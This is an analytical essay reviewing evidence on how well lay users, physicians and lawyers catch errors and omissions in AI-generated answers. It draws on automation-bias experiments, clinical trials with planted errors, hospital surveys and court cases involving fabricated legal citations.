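The last two rows are calculated from the rates of acceptance and correct judgement, assuming 30% of the answers are wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the groups behaved very differently. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly every right answer and missed about 60% of the wrong ones. People with the three paragraphs caught the most errors and also rejected the most right answers.

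Participants did not notice the problem, and all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. They also trusted the three kinds of supporting information about equally. But those who read the AI explanation rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who read the article.

People with the full article did better than those with the AI explanation on lists and summaries, but the two groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as where a study took place. Irons and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but medical and legal answers look more like the summaries than the short facts.

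This experiment doesn't isolate fluency either. The AI explanation read smoothly, but it also gave a verdict, and the group that saw it could not open the original text. Irons and colleagues favour an explanation from older research on automation, which found that people often do better when a machine gathers information for them, but become worse at catching its errors when it also recommends a decision. People then disengage from the task and know less about the situation. On this view, a model's smooth prose may matter less than the verdict it gives.

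### Reading the answer first

A reviewer who reads an answer before the evidence starts the check with a conclusion in mind. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that fits what one already believes and give it more weight. In the leaking-roof example, a lawyer who has just read that the time limit runs from discovery will look for the word "discovery" in the statute, find it, and feel that the check is complete. A lawyer who started with the statute would be more likely to read the neighbouring sections, where there might be an outer deadline.

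*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI's agreement affects people's willingness to reconsider. In the experiment, 81 lay people read descriptions of symptoms, chose the most likely of three diagnoses, and then heard a recorded AI recommendation. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. They also became more confident after the AI agreed, and took longer to decide after it disagreed.

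It is reasonable to keep a diagnosis when a second source agrees with it, and the experiment did not assess whether any diagnosis was correct. But the person and the AI may share a mistake. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake. An answer can similarly reinforce a mistaken assumption in a user's question by repeating it.

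More time may weaken anchoring, though the evidence is mixed. In another cited experiment, people who had 25 seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10. But time pressure reduced the pathologists' tendency to stick with a shared mistake.

None of these experiments tracked which evidence people looked for after reading an answer. The claim that an answer influences this search comes from general research on confirmation bias, and applying it to AI answer tools is still an inference.

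Omissions give readers none of the cues that made people more careful in these experiments. A wrong date can conflict with the source, and two figures can contradict each other, but a missing exception conflicts with nothing on the page. Readers who don't already know about the exception will find it only by searching more widely or asking a further question.

Fewer people wanted to ask a follow-up question when an answer looked well supported. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, the share who did fell to 13% for right answers with both an explanation and sources, and to 26% for wrong ones. A right answer can still leave out something the reader needs. The experiments on wording, length and citations all tested wrong statements, not omissions, so they probably understate how much people can miss when an answer seems complete.

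People may miss more when they are shown shorter evidence. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw retrieved passages worked faster than those who searched the full text, but missed more of the key information.

### Whether expertise protects

The main experiments provide little evidence about experts, often by design. Zhang and colleagues excluded people who knew the subjects well, and Palod and colleagues recruited people who could follow the explanations but probably not solve the problems. This makes it easier to see how presentation affects people who can't judge the content. A cardiologist reading about heart failure can compare the answer with what she knows and may notice an error however well the answer is written.

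Some findings suggest that specialist knowledge helps people catch wrong answers. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report that an earlier study of AI support for clinical decisions found non-specialists especially likely to accept wrong recommendations. General education is a less dependable safeguard. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with college degrees trusted AI search answers more than people without degrees did, although adding reference links raised trust less among those with degrees.

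Professionals are susceptible too. Besides the pathologists, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw an AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. Preliminary evidence also suggests that a language model's errors can mislead medically trained people who know about AI. Trials with physicians test this more directly.

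Professionals also ask many questions outside their own specialty. A family doctor asking about a rare cancer drug may be closer to the lay participants in these experiments than to an oncologist, although she knows how to read a study and which sources to trust.

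## How well do clinicians catch wrong AI answers?

Physicians miss many wrong AI answers, even when they are trained in AI and have time to check. They also leave much good AI advice unused. The best evidence comes from two randomised trials, one on each problem. Evidence from everyday practice is more limited and comes mostly from surveys, interviews and software logs.

### A trial with planted errors

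*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial on wrong AI answers that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's original, error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

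Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians with error-free advice also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

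These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer because they include the three cases in which the second group also saw sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with a planted error. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the second group never saw the errors. If those physicians did as well as the group with error-free advice, the ones who read a wrong recommendation got the diagnosis right only about half the time.

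This rough calculation comes from a small trial and isn't quite a detection rate, since a doctor can notice that the advice is wrong and still choose another wrong diagnosis. The share of wrong advice was also far higher than a good tool would produce. With three errors in six cases, an alert physician had several chances to become suspicious, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. But the researchers chose the errors, which may have been harder to spot than the ones ChatGPT makes on its own.

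A more important limitation is that no group worked without AI. The control group saw correct AI advice, so the 14 points measure the difference between getting correct advice and getting partly wrong advice. We can't tell from them whether the physicians did better or worse with ChatGPT than they would have alone.

Whether consulting the tool helps clinicians overall depends on how well they would have done without it. If they would have put the right diagnosis first in 80% of these cases, good advice would raise that figure by about 10 points and bad advice would lower it by about 18, so the tool would help overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 36% of cases. If they would have managed 88% unaided, good advice would add very little, and the tool would have to be wrong in fewer than about 9% of cases to help overall.

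*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy to significantly below the baseline. Correct recommendations greatly improved it.

Specialist experience only partly helps clinicians catch wrong AI answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, to build trust, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

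| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not learn which of its radiologists could resist a wrong suggestion. The radiologists were specialists working in their own field with the evidence in front of them, yet a suggested category was enough to mislead them, even without a fluent explanation or list of references. The experiment does differ from a literature search, where a doctor can look up the source of a claim.

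### Does it matter that the wrong advice came from AI?

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source makes doctors' diagnoses less accurate. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, or hears one from a senior colleague, will probably also do worse than a doctor who was told the right one. On this view, the trial measured the effect of misinformation, and the researchers had no grounds for blaming automation in particular.

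The objection is right about the cause. According to *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's public registration, the researchers set out to measure automation bias. To isolate it, they would have needed another group that received the same wrong advice attributed to a different source, such as a consultant. The scores also don't distinguish physicians who looked for contrary evidence and found the advice convincing from those who copied it without thinking, and only the second group clearly fits the definition of automation bias.

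The cause matters less, however, in judging whether a human check works. Physicians who had better training in AI than most, and who did not have to look at the advice, often failed to catch its errors. Even if a textbook would have misled them just as easily, that would not make their check of an AI answer more reliable.

A fault in a popular tool is also more worrying than a colleague's mistake, which reaches only a few patients, because the tool can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. OpenEvidence received 30 million questions and consultations from doctors in one month in spring 2026, according to company figures in the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*. A second opinion gives little protection if the second doctor asks the same tool.

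Two of the critics, Rodman and Zwaan, have proposed a different test for these systems: whether a doctor and an AI together do better than human reasoning alone. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises the proposal. Qazi and colleagues could not answer that question because their study had no group working without AI. Rodman was also a senior author of NOHARM, whose trial did include such a group.

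### Good advice left unused

Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on their own and, in April 2026, also gave NOHARM cases to 101 fully qualified American physicians. Nearly all worked in internal, family or emergency medicine, and about half worked at academic medical centres. The cases were problems for which a generalist might consult an AI answer tool.

Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions. In the first, they could search the internet and use standard references but not AI tools. In the second, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, which was then the strongest model on the benchmark when models were prompted for a short, complete answer. In the third, they could use anything, including ChatGPT and commercial clinical tools. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and scored all 606 plans against the same checklists used for the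 AI systems.

The plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, but many physicians made little or no use of it. The difference in scores between physicians who used AI and those who did not was larger than the difference between conditions. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the physicians chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

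Even with AI, the physicians scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Transcripts of their chats show that this was partly because they often left GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the advice alone, because the physicians had also included appropriate actions that the model missed.

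Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not write better plans. The gap also does not seem to come from how much of the case a physician enters. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* sorted chat logs from two earlier trials into four groups, by whether physicians pasted in the whole case, pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short search queries. None of the four approaches was associated with higher scores.

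Older trials found a similar pattern. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial on patient care found a modest improvement.

The scoring probably exaggerates how much good advice the physicians failed to use. As with the AI systems, the grader could count routine advice as missing if the plan only implied it. The instructions did ask for a complete plan, but Wu and colleagues suspect that many physicians do not consider some counselling and follow-up part of a consultation reply. The checklists also favour long plans somewhat, because the experts rated only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost, whereas a physician in a real clinic may have good reason not to add another test,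 even a sensible one.

The checklists may also favour the models because eight language models produced the first list of possible actions for each case, which physicians then merged, checked and rated. A useful idea that came only from a doctor's experience could have been missing from the list and so earned no points. This can't easily explain the benefit of AI over conventional resources, since the researchers scored all the physicians in the same way, but it makes the comparison between physicians and AI systems less certain.

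### How both failures can happen

Each trial was designed to reveal mainly one failure. Qazi and colleagues made half of one group's advice wrong, so the obvious way to lose marks was to accept wrong advice. In the NOHARM trial, GPT-5.4's advice was mostly sound, so physicians lost more marks by leaving it out. Wu and colleagues counted the appropriate recommendations that physicians dropped from their plans, which does not show how many harmful ones they would have caught. The Qazi trial therefore mainly measures the detection rate, while the NOHARM trial comes closer to measuring the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils.

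The tasks also differed, and a wrong diagnosis is easier to adopt than a correct management plan. A diagnosis is a single idea that a doctor can take from an answer at a glance. A management plan may have a dozen parts, and to use them all a doctor has to read each one, decide whether it suits the patient and write it down.

A hurried reader could therefore make both mistakes with the same answer. Suppose an AI answer wrongly names pneumonia as the likely cause of a patient's breathlessness, but further down recommends a blood test to help rule out a clot in the lung. A doctor who reads only the first line will accept the wrong diagnosis and skip the test that might have exposed it. Neither trial tracked what the physicians read, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the short conversations in the NOHARM trial.

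If it is right, telling doctors to trust AI less would be a poor remedy, because they might reject more wrong diagnoses but would probably also ignore more of the useful tests. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested a prompt meant to get physicians to adjust their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

### Letters, records and patient messages

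Trials show what physicians do when they know they will be scored. For ordinary work, the most direct figures on checking come from *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), a survey of physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, about using AI to write clinical documents. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used it this way at least once a week, mostly with ChatGPT and mostly for discharge summaries and referral or discharge letters.

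These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Among them, 64% had come across at least one clinically relevant error, meaning one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if left uncorrected. The questionnaire's examples included a wrong dose, an invented finding and a missing diagnosis.

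The true share of checked documents may be below 70%, because people tend to describe themselves as more diligent than they are. Some users may also have skimmed the other 30% sensibly, saving the full check for documents where a mistake was likely. The 64% is the share of people who had ever noticed an error, and people who never check won't report any. It therefore doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong or how often users caught the errors.

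Survey respondents who had come across an error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had not. Seeing a mistake may have taught them to be careful, but it is just as likely that careful people find more mistakes.

Users who trusted the AI's accuracy more tended to check its answers less. The correlation was −0.31, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. With only 56 users, the true correlation could be close to zero or considerably stronger. People may check less because they trust the tool, or trust it because they check too little to find its errors.

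These users' trust in the accuracy of AI text averaged only 44 out of 100, and 73% of them worried about factual errors, about the same share as among non-users. They also estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day. Users who worry about errors can still skip the check when they use the tool to save time. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, similarly notes that hospitals often adopt AI tools to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit.

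AI drafts of replies to patients put the physician in a similar position. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. When hospitals tried the drafts in live use, clinicians used few of them and had to edit nearly all of those. The drafts were usually longer than the clinicians' own messages, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts eased their workload. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a large study by Sarah Preum and colleagues in which errors and unnecessary details in the drafts gave physicians more editing to do.

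Frequent editing is a good sign because it means somebody read the draft, but they may still have missed errors. For example, a doctor can shorten a message and make it friendlier while leaving a wrong instruction in place.

It is debatable how far these findings apply to search answers. A letter is far easier to check in one respect, because the doctor usually knows the patient and can compare each sentence with the record. A doctor who asks a search tool about a rare drug doesn't know the answer, and has to open and read an outside source to check it. If professionals check only 70% of the documents they are best placed to check, there is little reason to expect them to check a higher share of search answers.

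On the other hand, doctors may take more care over a question about treatment than over a routine discharge letter. The two uses also overlap, since nearly half of the regular users in Timișoara had AI summarise medical literature, which is close to what an answer tool does. But respondents gave only one overall percentage for the outputs they checked, so we can't tell whether they checked those summaries more or less often than other outputs.

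Omissions are a problem in both AI-generated summaries and AI search answers. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which reviewers rated the AI and physician versions equal in overall quality, although the AI versions contained more errors, mostly omissions, and had more potential for harm. To find what is missing, a reviewer has to go back to the patient's record or, for a search answer, run a second search.

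### Why clinical failures rarely surface

In court, the opposing lawyer gains from finding a false citation, but nobody in medicine has that role. The AI answer appears on one doctor's screen, and the patient's record will usually contain the doctor's decision without the answer behind it. The next clinician who sees the prescription has no reason to wonder which study supports it. Patients, who have the most to lose from a wrong answer, are in the worst position to check it.

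Harm to a patient also has many possible causes. Suppose the Toronto doctor had accepted the three-year screening interval for her transplant patient, and the patient had developed cervical cancer four years later. The long interval might be to blame, but so might the drugs that suppress the patient's immune system, a missed appointment or a test that failed to pick up abnormal cells. An investigator who suspected the interval would still have to trace it to an answer the doctor had read years earlier. Many patients given the same wrong interval would never develop cancer, so nothing would prompt their doctors to look for the mistake.

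Mistakes are even harder to detect when a doctor rejects a correct answer and continues with the usual treatment. The patient may recover more slowly or less fully, but this looks like ordinary illness, so nobody reports it.

Hospital systems for reporting harm miss most of it. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that more than 95% of the adverse events documented in medical records never reach official adverse-event records. An AI answer that contributed to the harm would often not be recorded anywhere, even in the patient's medical record.

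Reports that do mention AI are hard to interpret. *From model failure to system harm* explains that event counts usually lack a reliable figure for how often clinicians used the tool, and often can't separate the AI's contribution to the harm from other causes. Twenty reports could come from a dangerous product with few users or a safe one with many. The article proposes that each report record the product and version, the question asked, the answer given, what the user did next, how severe the result was and, where possible, the number of uses. It also notes that few studies follow a hazard from the AI's output through the clinician's response to the patient's outcome.

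A hospital can't collect such reports on a tool if it doesn't know its staff are using it. OpenEvidence spread as "shadow AI", according to the Miami Herald, with doctors downloading the free app without their employers' oversight. Executives at Mount Sinai in New York learned in a meeting with the company that a third of the health system's 9,000 doctors were already regular users. Mount Sinai has since made the use official by deciding to link to OpenEvidence from its patient records.

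### What software logs reveal

A hospital that runs its own AI tool can log how staff use it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how staff used an AI assistant that the university hospital Saint-Luc in Brussels built into its patient record system. The assistant listed the sources it consulted for every answer, and outside documents opened in a window within the record. Users could rate each answer and choose a reason for the rating, such as an omission or a hallucination.

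In a month-long pilot with 28 senior physicians, users rated only 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. Of the sixteen reasons given for negative ratings, six were omissions, the most common reason, two were factual errors and one was a hallucination. These numbers are very small, but they match the NOHARM benchmark, in which most of the severe errors were omissions. The hospital later opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it over five months, but the volume of feedback was lower than in the pilot.

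The assistant's error rate can't be inferred from the 22 complaints about its 815 answers (less than 3%). Griot and colleagues think that busy clinicians gave feedback only when an answer was strikingly good or bad. The ratings they did give are also an unreliable record of errors. One physician rated an answer positively but commented that it had misreported an eye operation, naming one muscle where the surgeon's letter described two. By contrast, the only reported hallucination happened to be true. The assistant had stated that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient, which was nowhere in the notes.

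Ratings also don't record whether a physician opened the sources before deciding. No one seems to have published a log of how often clinicians click on the citations in an AI answer, though a company such as OpenEvidence could presumably count the clicks. The nearest evidence comes from interviews in an NBC News report, relayed by Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. Most of the doctors interviewed said they follow the links in OpenEvidence only when they get an unexpected result.

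This evidence is weak because the doctors were describing their own habits to a journalist, but it is believable. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, lay people checked the citations for fewer than one answer in ten. If doctors usually expect the answer they get, they may not check much more often.

Checking sources only when an answer is surprising has some merit as a way to save time. When an answer contradicts what a doctor believes, one of the two is wrong, and reading the source is a good way to find out which. This helps prevent the doctor from dismissing a correct answer just because it is unfamiliar. A doctor who knows the field well will also be surprised by many of the tool's worst mistakes, and so will check them.

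But surprise is an unreliable sign of error when the doctor and the tool share a mistake or the doctor is working outside their own field, and an omission rarely surprises anyone. A Pap test every three years is a familiar recommendation for a 27-year-old woman, so a doctor who checked only surprising answers would have had no reason to open either link.

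## How well do lawyers and courts catch wrong AI answers?

Lawyers' mistakes are better documented than doctors'. By late November 2026, courts around the world had dealt with more than 2,300 cases involving false material from AI. In at least one, five lawyers had signed a document that none of them had checked. These cases are good evidence of how checks fail, but not of how often, because courts don't record errors that lawyers correct before filing.

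### The five errors in *United States v. Farris*

The Sixth Circuit removed a lawyer from *United States v. Farris* in April 2026 over briefs with false quotations. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case, and the trial judge applied a sentencing rule that increases the penalty for leaders. His court-appointed lawyer appealed the increase. A staff member uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, a legal publisher's AI tool, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer then spent six hours adding to it, and prepared the reply brief in the same way.

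Five errors were still there when he filed.

| What the brief claimed | What the source contains | Test that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines | No such words | Does the source exist? |
| A quotation from *United States v. Washington* | No such words | Does the source exist? |
| A quotation from *United States v. Anthony* | No such words | Does the source exist? |
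| *Washington* reversed a similar increase | The court upheld the increase | Does it support the claim? |
| *Anthony* cancelled an increase because nothing showed that the defendant directed anyone | The court cancelled it on a narrow point about counting, and the defendant had admitted directing others | Does it support the claim? Does it apply here? |

The commentary and both cases are real, so clicking on the links would not have revealed any fabrication. An invented quotation counts as a fabricated source even when the case it is attributed to exists. To find one, the reviewer has to search the document for the quoted words, which takes seconds. The judges did this, then looked for similar language elsewhere and found none, which made an innocent mix-up between cases unlikely.

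Anyone who read how *Washington* ended would have seen that it went against Farris. *Anthony* would have been harder to catch, because the court in that case did cancel the increase. A reviewer who checked only who won would have accepted it, and only the reasoning would have shown that the case had no bearing on Farris's argument. A citator would probably not have helped with either case, since nothing in the opinion suggests that a later court had overturned them. A separate search for cases against Farris might well have returned *Washington* as one of them.

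At the six minutes per claim assumed earlier, checking all five would have taken half an hour. The lawyer had six hours and, by his own account, used them to supplement the draft. Doctors who polish an AI-drafted message to a patient can leave a wrong instruction in place, and something similar seems to have happened here. Two of the invented quotations also went into the reply brief.

The judges' first clue was a file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", which is not reassuring. They found the bad citations later, when they reviewed the substance of the briefs, and might have found them without that clue.

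The lawyer, who had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice, was removed from the case and lost his fee for the appeal. The court sent its opinion to its chief judge, to consider discipline, and to the Kentucky bar. Farris was not to blame for this, but he had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again.

### What the case counts measure

The main count of such failures is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in 2025. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. The database listed 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The software vendor Vaquill found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October, or about two-thirds, were American.

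The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the fall may disappear as late entries are added. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 cases in the database at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 230 older cases were added after 2025 ended, and the latest quarters will probably grow too.

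Some evidence also suggests that models have not steadily improved. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% with early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the experiment doesn't show whether models improved during 2026.

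Liu and colleagues also found that later models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 was a landmark that more than 500 other decisions had cited, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o version. A lawyer may notice a mistake about a famous case from memory but has to look up an obscure one.

The errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February opinion in which the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. So fewer reported cases could mean that lawyers are filing fewer errors, or that opponents and judges are missing more of these subtler ones.

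### Why a count can't give a failure rate

A false citation reaches Charlotin's database only if the tool makes the error, the person filing misses it, someone else notices it, and a judge writes about it in a decision that Charlotin can find. If *N* draft filings contain an AI error, *d* is the share that filers catch, and *p* is the chance that a missed error ends up in a published decision, the database count is *N*(1 − *d*)*p*. Only this count is known, not the values of *N*, *d* and *p*.

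The 2,334 cases in the database are consistent with filers catching either 90% or 50% of the drafts that contained AI errors. Suppose, for illustration, that AI tools had put errors into 100,000 draft filings. If the filers caught 90% of these, 10,000 would have reached a court, and the database would contain about 23% of them. If the filers caught 50%, 50,000 would have reached a court, and the database would contain about 5% of them.

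*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with the 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gives a rate of one in 41,000. But most of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI research, and Clio concedes that the true number of bad filings is almost certainly higher because some go unnoticed. The rate is roughly the chance that a random lawsuit produces a publicly documented hallucination, so it doesn't help a lawyer decide whether to trust a colleague's check.

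Even the count of known failures is incomplete. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while UNC Law Library found warnings about suspect citations on 889 decisions in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw. The federal totals were fairly close, and most of the gap was in state cases, where Charlotin had about 340 and Westlaw had 152.

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, includes one who caught wrong AI answers. The defender asked the Westlaw and Lexis tools legal questions and got plausible text citing real cases, but on reading the cases often found that they did not support the principle. The defender gave the example of an answer about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. Errors caught this way may never reach a court or a database.

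### Small firms and the missing experiment

The best analysis of which lawyers get caught is Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. She took from Charlotin's database 114 American cases involving lawyers, dated June 2023 to October 2025, and looked up every firm. Of the 129 firms and offices, 50% were lawyers working alone, 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000.

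Small firms may check less carefully, since they have fewer assistants and a lawyer working alone has no colleague to read a draft. But small practices also make up much of the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would account for many of the cases even if they checked as well as everyone else. To compare the two groups, we would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each makes.

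Only 34 of the 114 decisions in her sample named a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw products in six and Lexis products in three. So errors from specialised tools were already getting past lawyers well before *Farris*. ChatGPT's lead may reflect how many people use it.

There seems to be no published experiment in which lawyers or law students check AI answers with planted errors, as physicians did in Pakistan. Such an experiment could measure how often they catch the errors. The nearest thing is a survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). Students who had come across fabricated citations several times scored their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, and those who had never seen one scored theirs at 2.8. As with the hospital staff in Timișoara, it is unclear which led to the other. Nobody tested whether the students who scored themselves highly could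 find an error.

To evaluate software, Liu and colleagues compiled 1,300 short legal passages and planted errors in them, such as a nonexistent case, a wrong page number or a quotation with a word or two changed. The same passages could be used for a proper test of lawyers, which would at least show which errors people miss most. It would also help to include passages that lawyers wrote without AI, because the software found several citation errors in briefs written before language models were available.

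### Five signatures and no check

Several people often handle a filing before it reaches the court, but errors can still get through. *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, describes in detail how five lawyers for Lexos, the patent owner, signed two briefs with false citations. All five admitted that they had not checked the citations.

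One lawyer in *Lexos*, who had practiced for more than thirty years, used ChatGPT to find supporting cases while two close relatives were dying. He also asked it to act as a judge and write an order denying the other side's motion. He was asking for support for a conclusion already reached, and ChatGPT supplied it. The brief cited a real decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, to argue that an expert can testify despite misreading a patent's terms, but in that decision the appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert for doing so. The brief also relied on *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, which does not exist. Its docket number belongs to a Social Security appeal that the *Lexos* judge had decided.

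The other four signers each had a reason for not looking:

- The lead lawyer never read either brief.
- A senior colleague never read them either, and was abroad on holiday when they went in.
- A junior associate fixed exhibit numbers and typing errors in the expert brief, and had no instruction to question a much more experienced lawyer's research.
- The local lawyer, who had to file the papers because the others were from out of state, received them on the day they were due. He read both in full, but no citation looked suspicious.

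The local lawyer is the most instructive of the four because he did read the briefs and could catch a mistake. In an earlier filing, he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the case and corrected it. But he opened a source only when something looked odd, as many doctors say they do. An invented citation is usually complete, so it gives this kind of reader no reason to check it.

The earlier calculation suggests that a second reviewer with the same skills might catch only about 28% of the errors the first one missed. In *Lexos*, the other signers caught none because no one had compared the citations with the cases. They each trusted the drafter, who said he may have thought he had already done the check. The court did not sanction the associate because it found that his superiors had put him in an untenable position, but it sanctioned the rest according to their roles. ip fray's *Patent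 lawyers slapped with 12000 fine for AI generated submissions* reports a fine of $12,000.

### Firms that had a policy

Three of the *Lexos* signers belonged to a firm that banned AI. The ban did not cover their co-counsel, who had his own practice and used ChatGPT. Other firms allow AI but require its answers to be checked, which seems more realistic, but that policy has also failed in some cases.

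In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Delaware judge Lori Will ordered the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger and one of its partners to explain a brief with fictitious citations and quotations. The partner had used AI to revise the text and blamed a paralegal's check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa's commentary on the outcome, reports that the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and that more than 200 employees had completed the firm's training. It also reports that the partner, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

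Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm because of its policy and training. She also declined to send him on an AI ethics course, since he had already taken several and leads the firm's training. Few lawyers probably knew more about the risk, but no one with enough experience to notice a false account of a case had checked it against the case itself.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a well-known Wall Street firm, had a similar failure in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that the firm wrote to a New York judge to apologise for an emergency motion. The motion had about 42 inaccuracies, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The firm conceded that its staff had not followed its AI policy, and PYMNTS reports that a second internal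 review also missed the errors.

At Sullivan & Cromwell, people broke the firm's rules and the back-up review did not catch it. At the Delaware firm, people checked the citations, but the check failed and the partner did not look again. Neither failure shows that policies are useless, because nobody outside these firms knows how many bad citations their reviewers removed from other filings. But both failures show that a firm can require a second review, and even carry one out, without the reviewer reading the cited decisions.

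### Opponents and judges

Opposing lawyers found the errors in *Lexos*, *Leiske* and the Sullivan & Cromwell motion. They are probably the strongest check in the system because they have a motive to look, know the area of law and usually subscribe to a legal database. In *Lexos*, Overstock's lawyers gave the court a table of the false and misleading citations.

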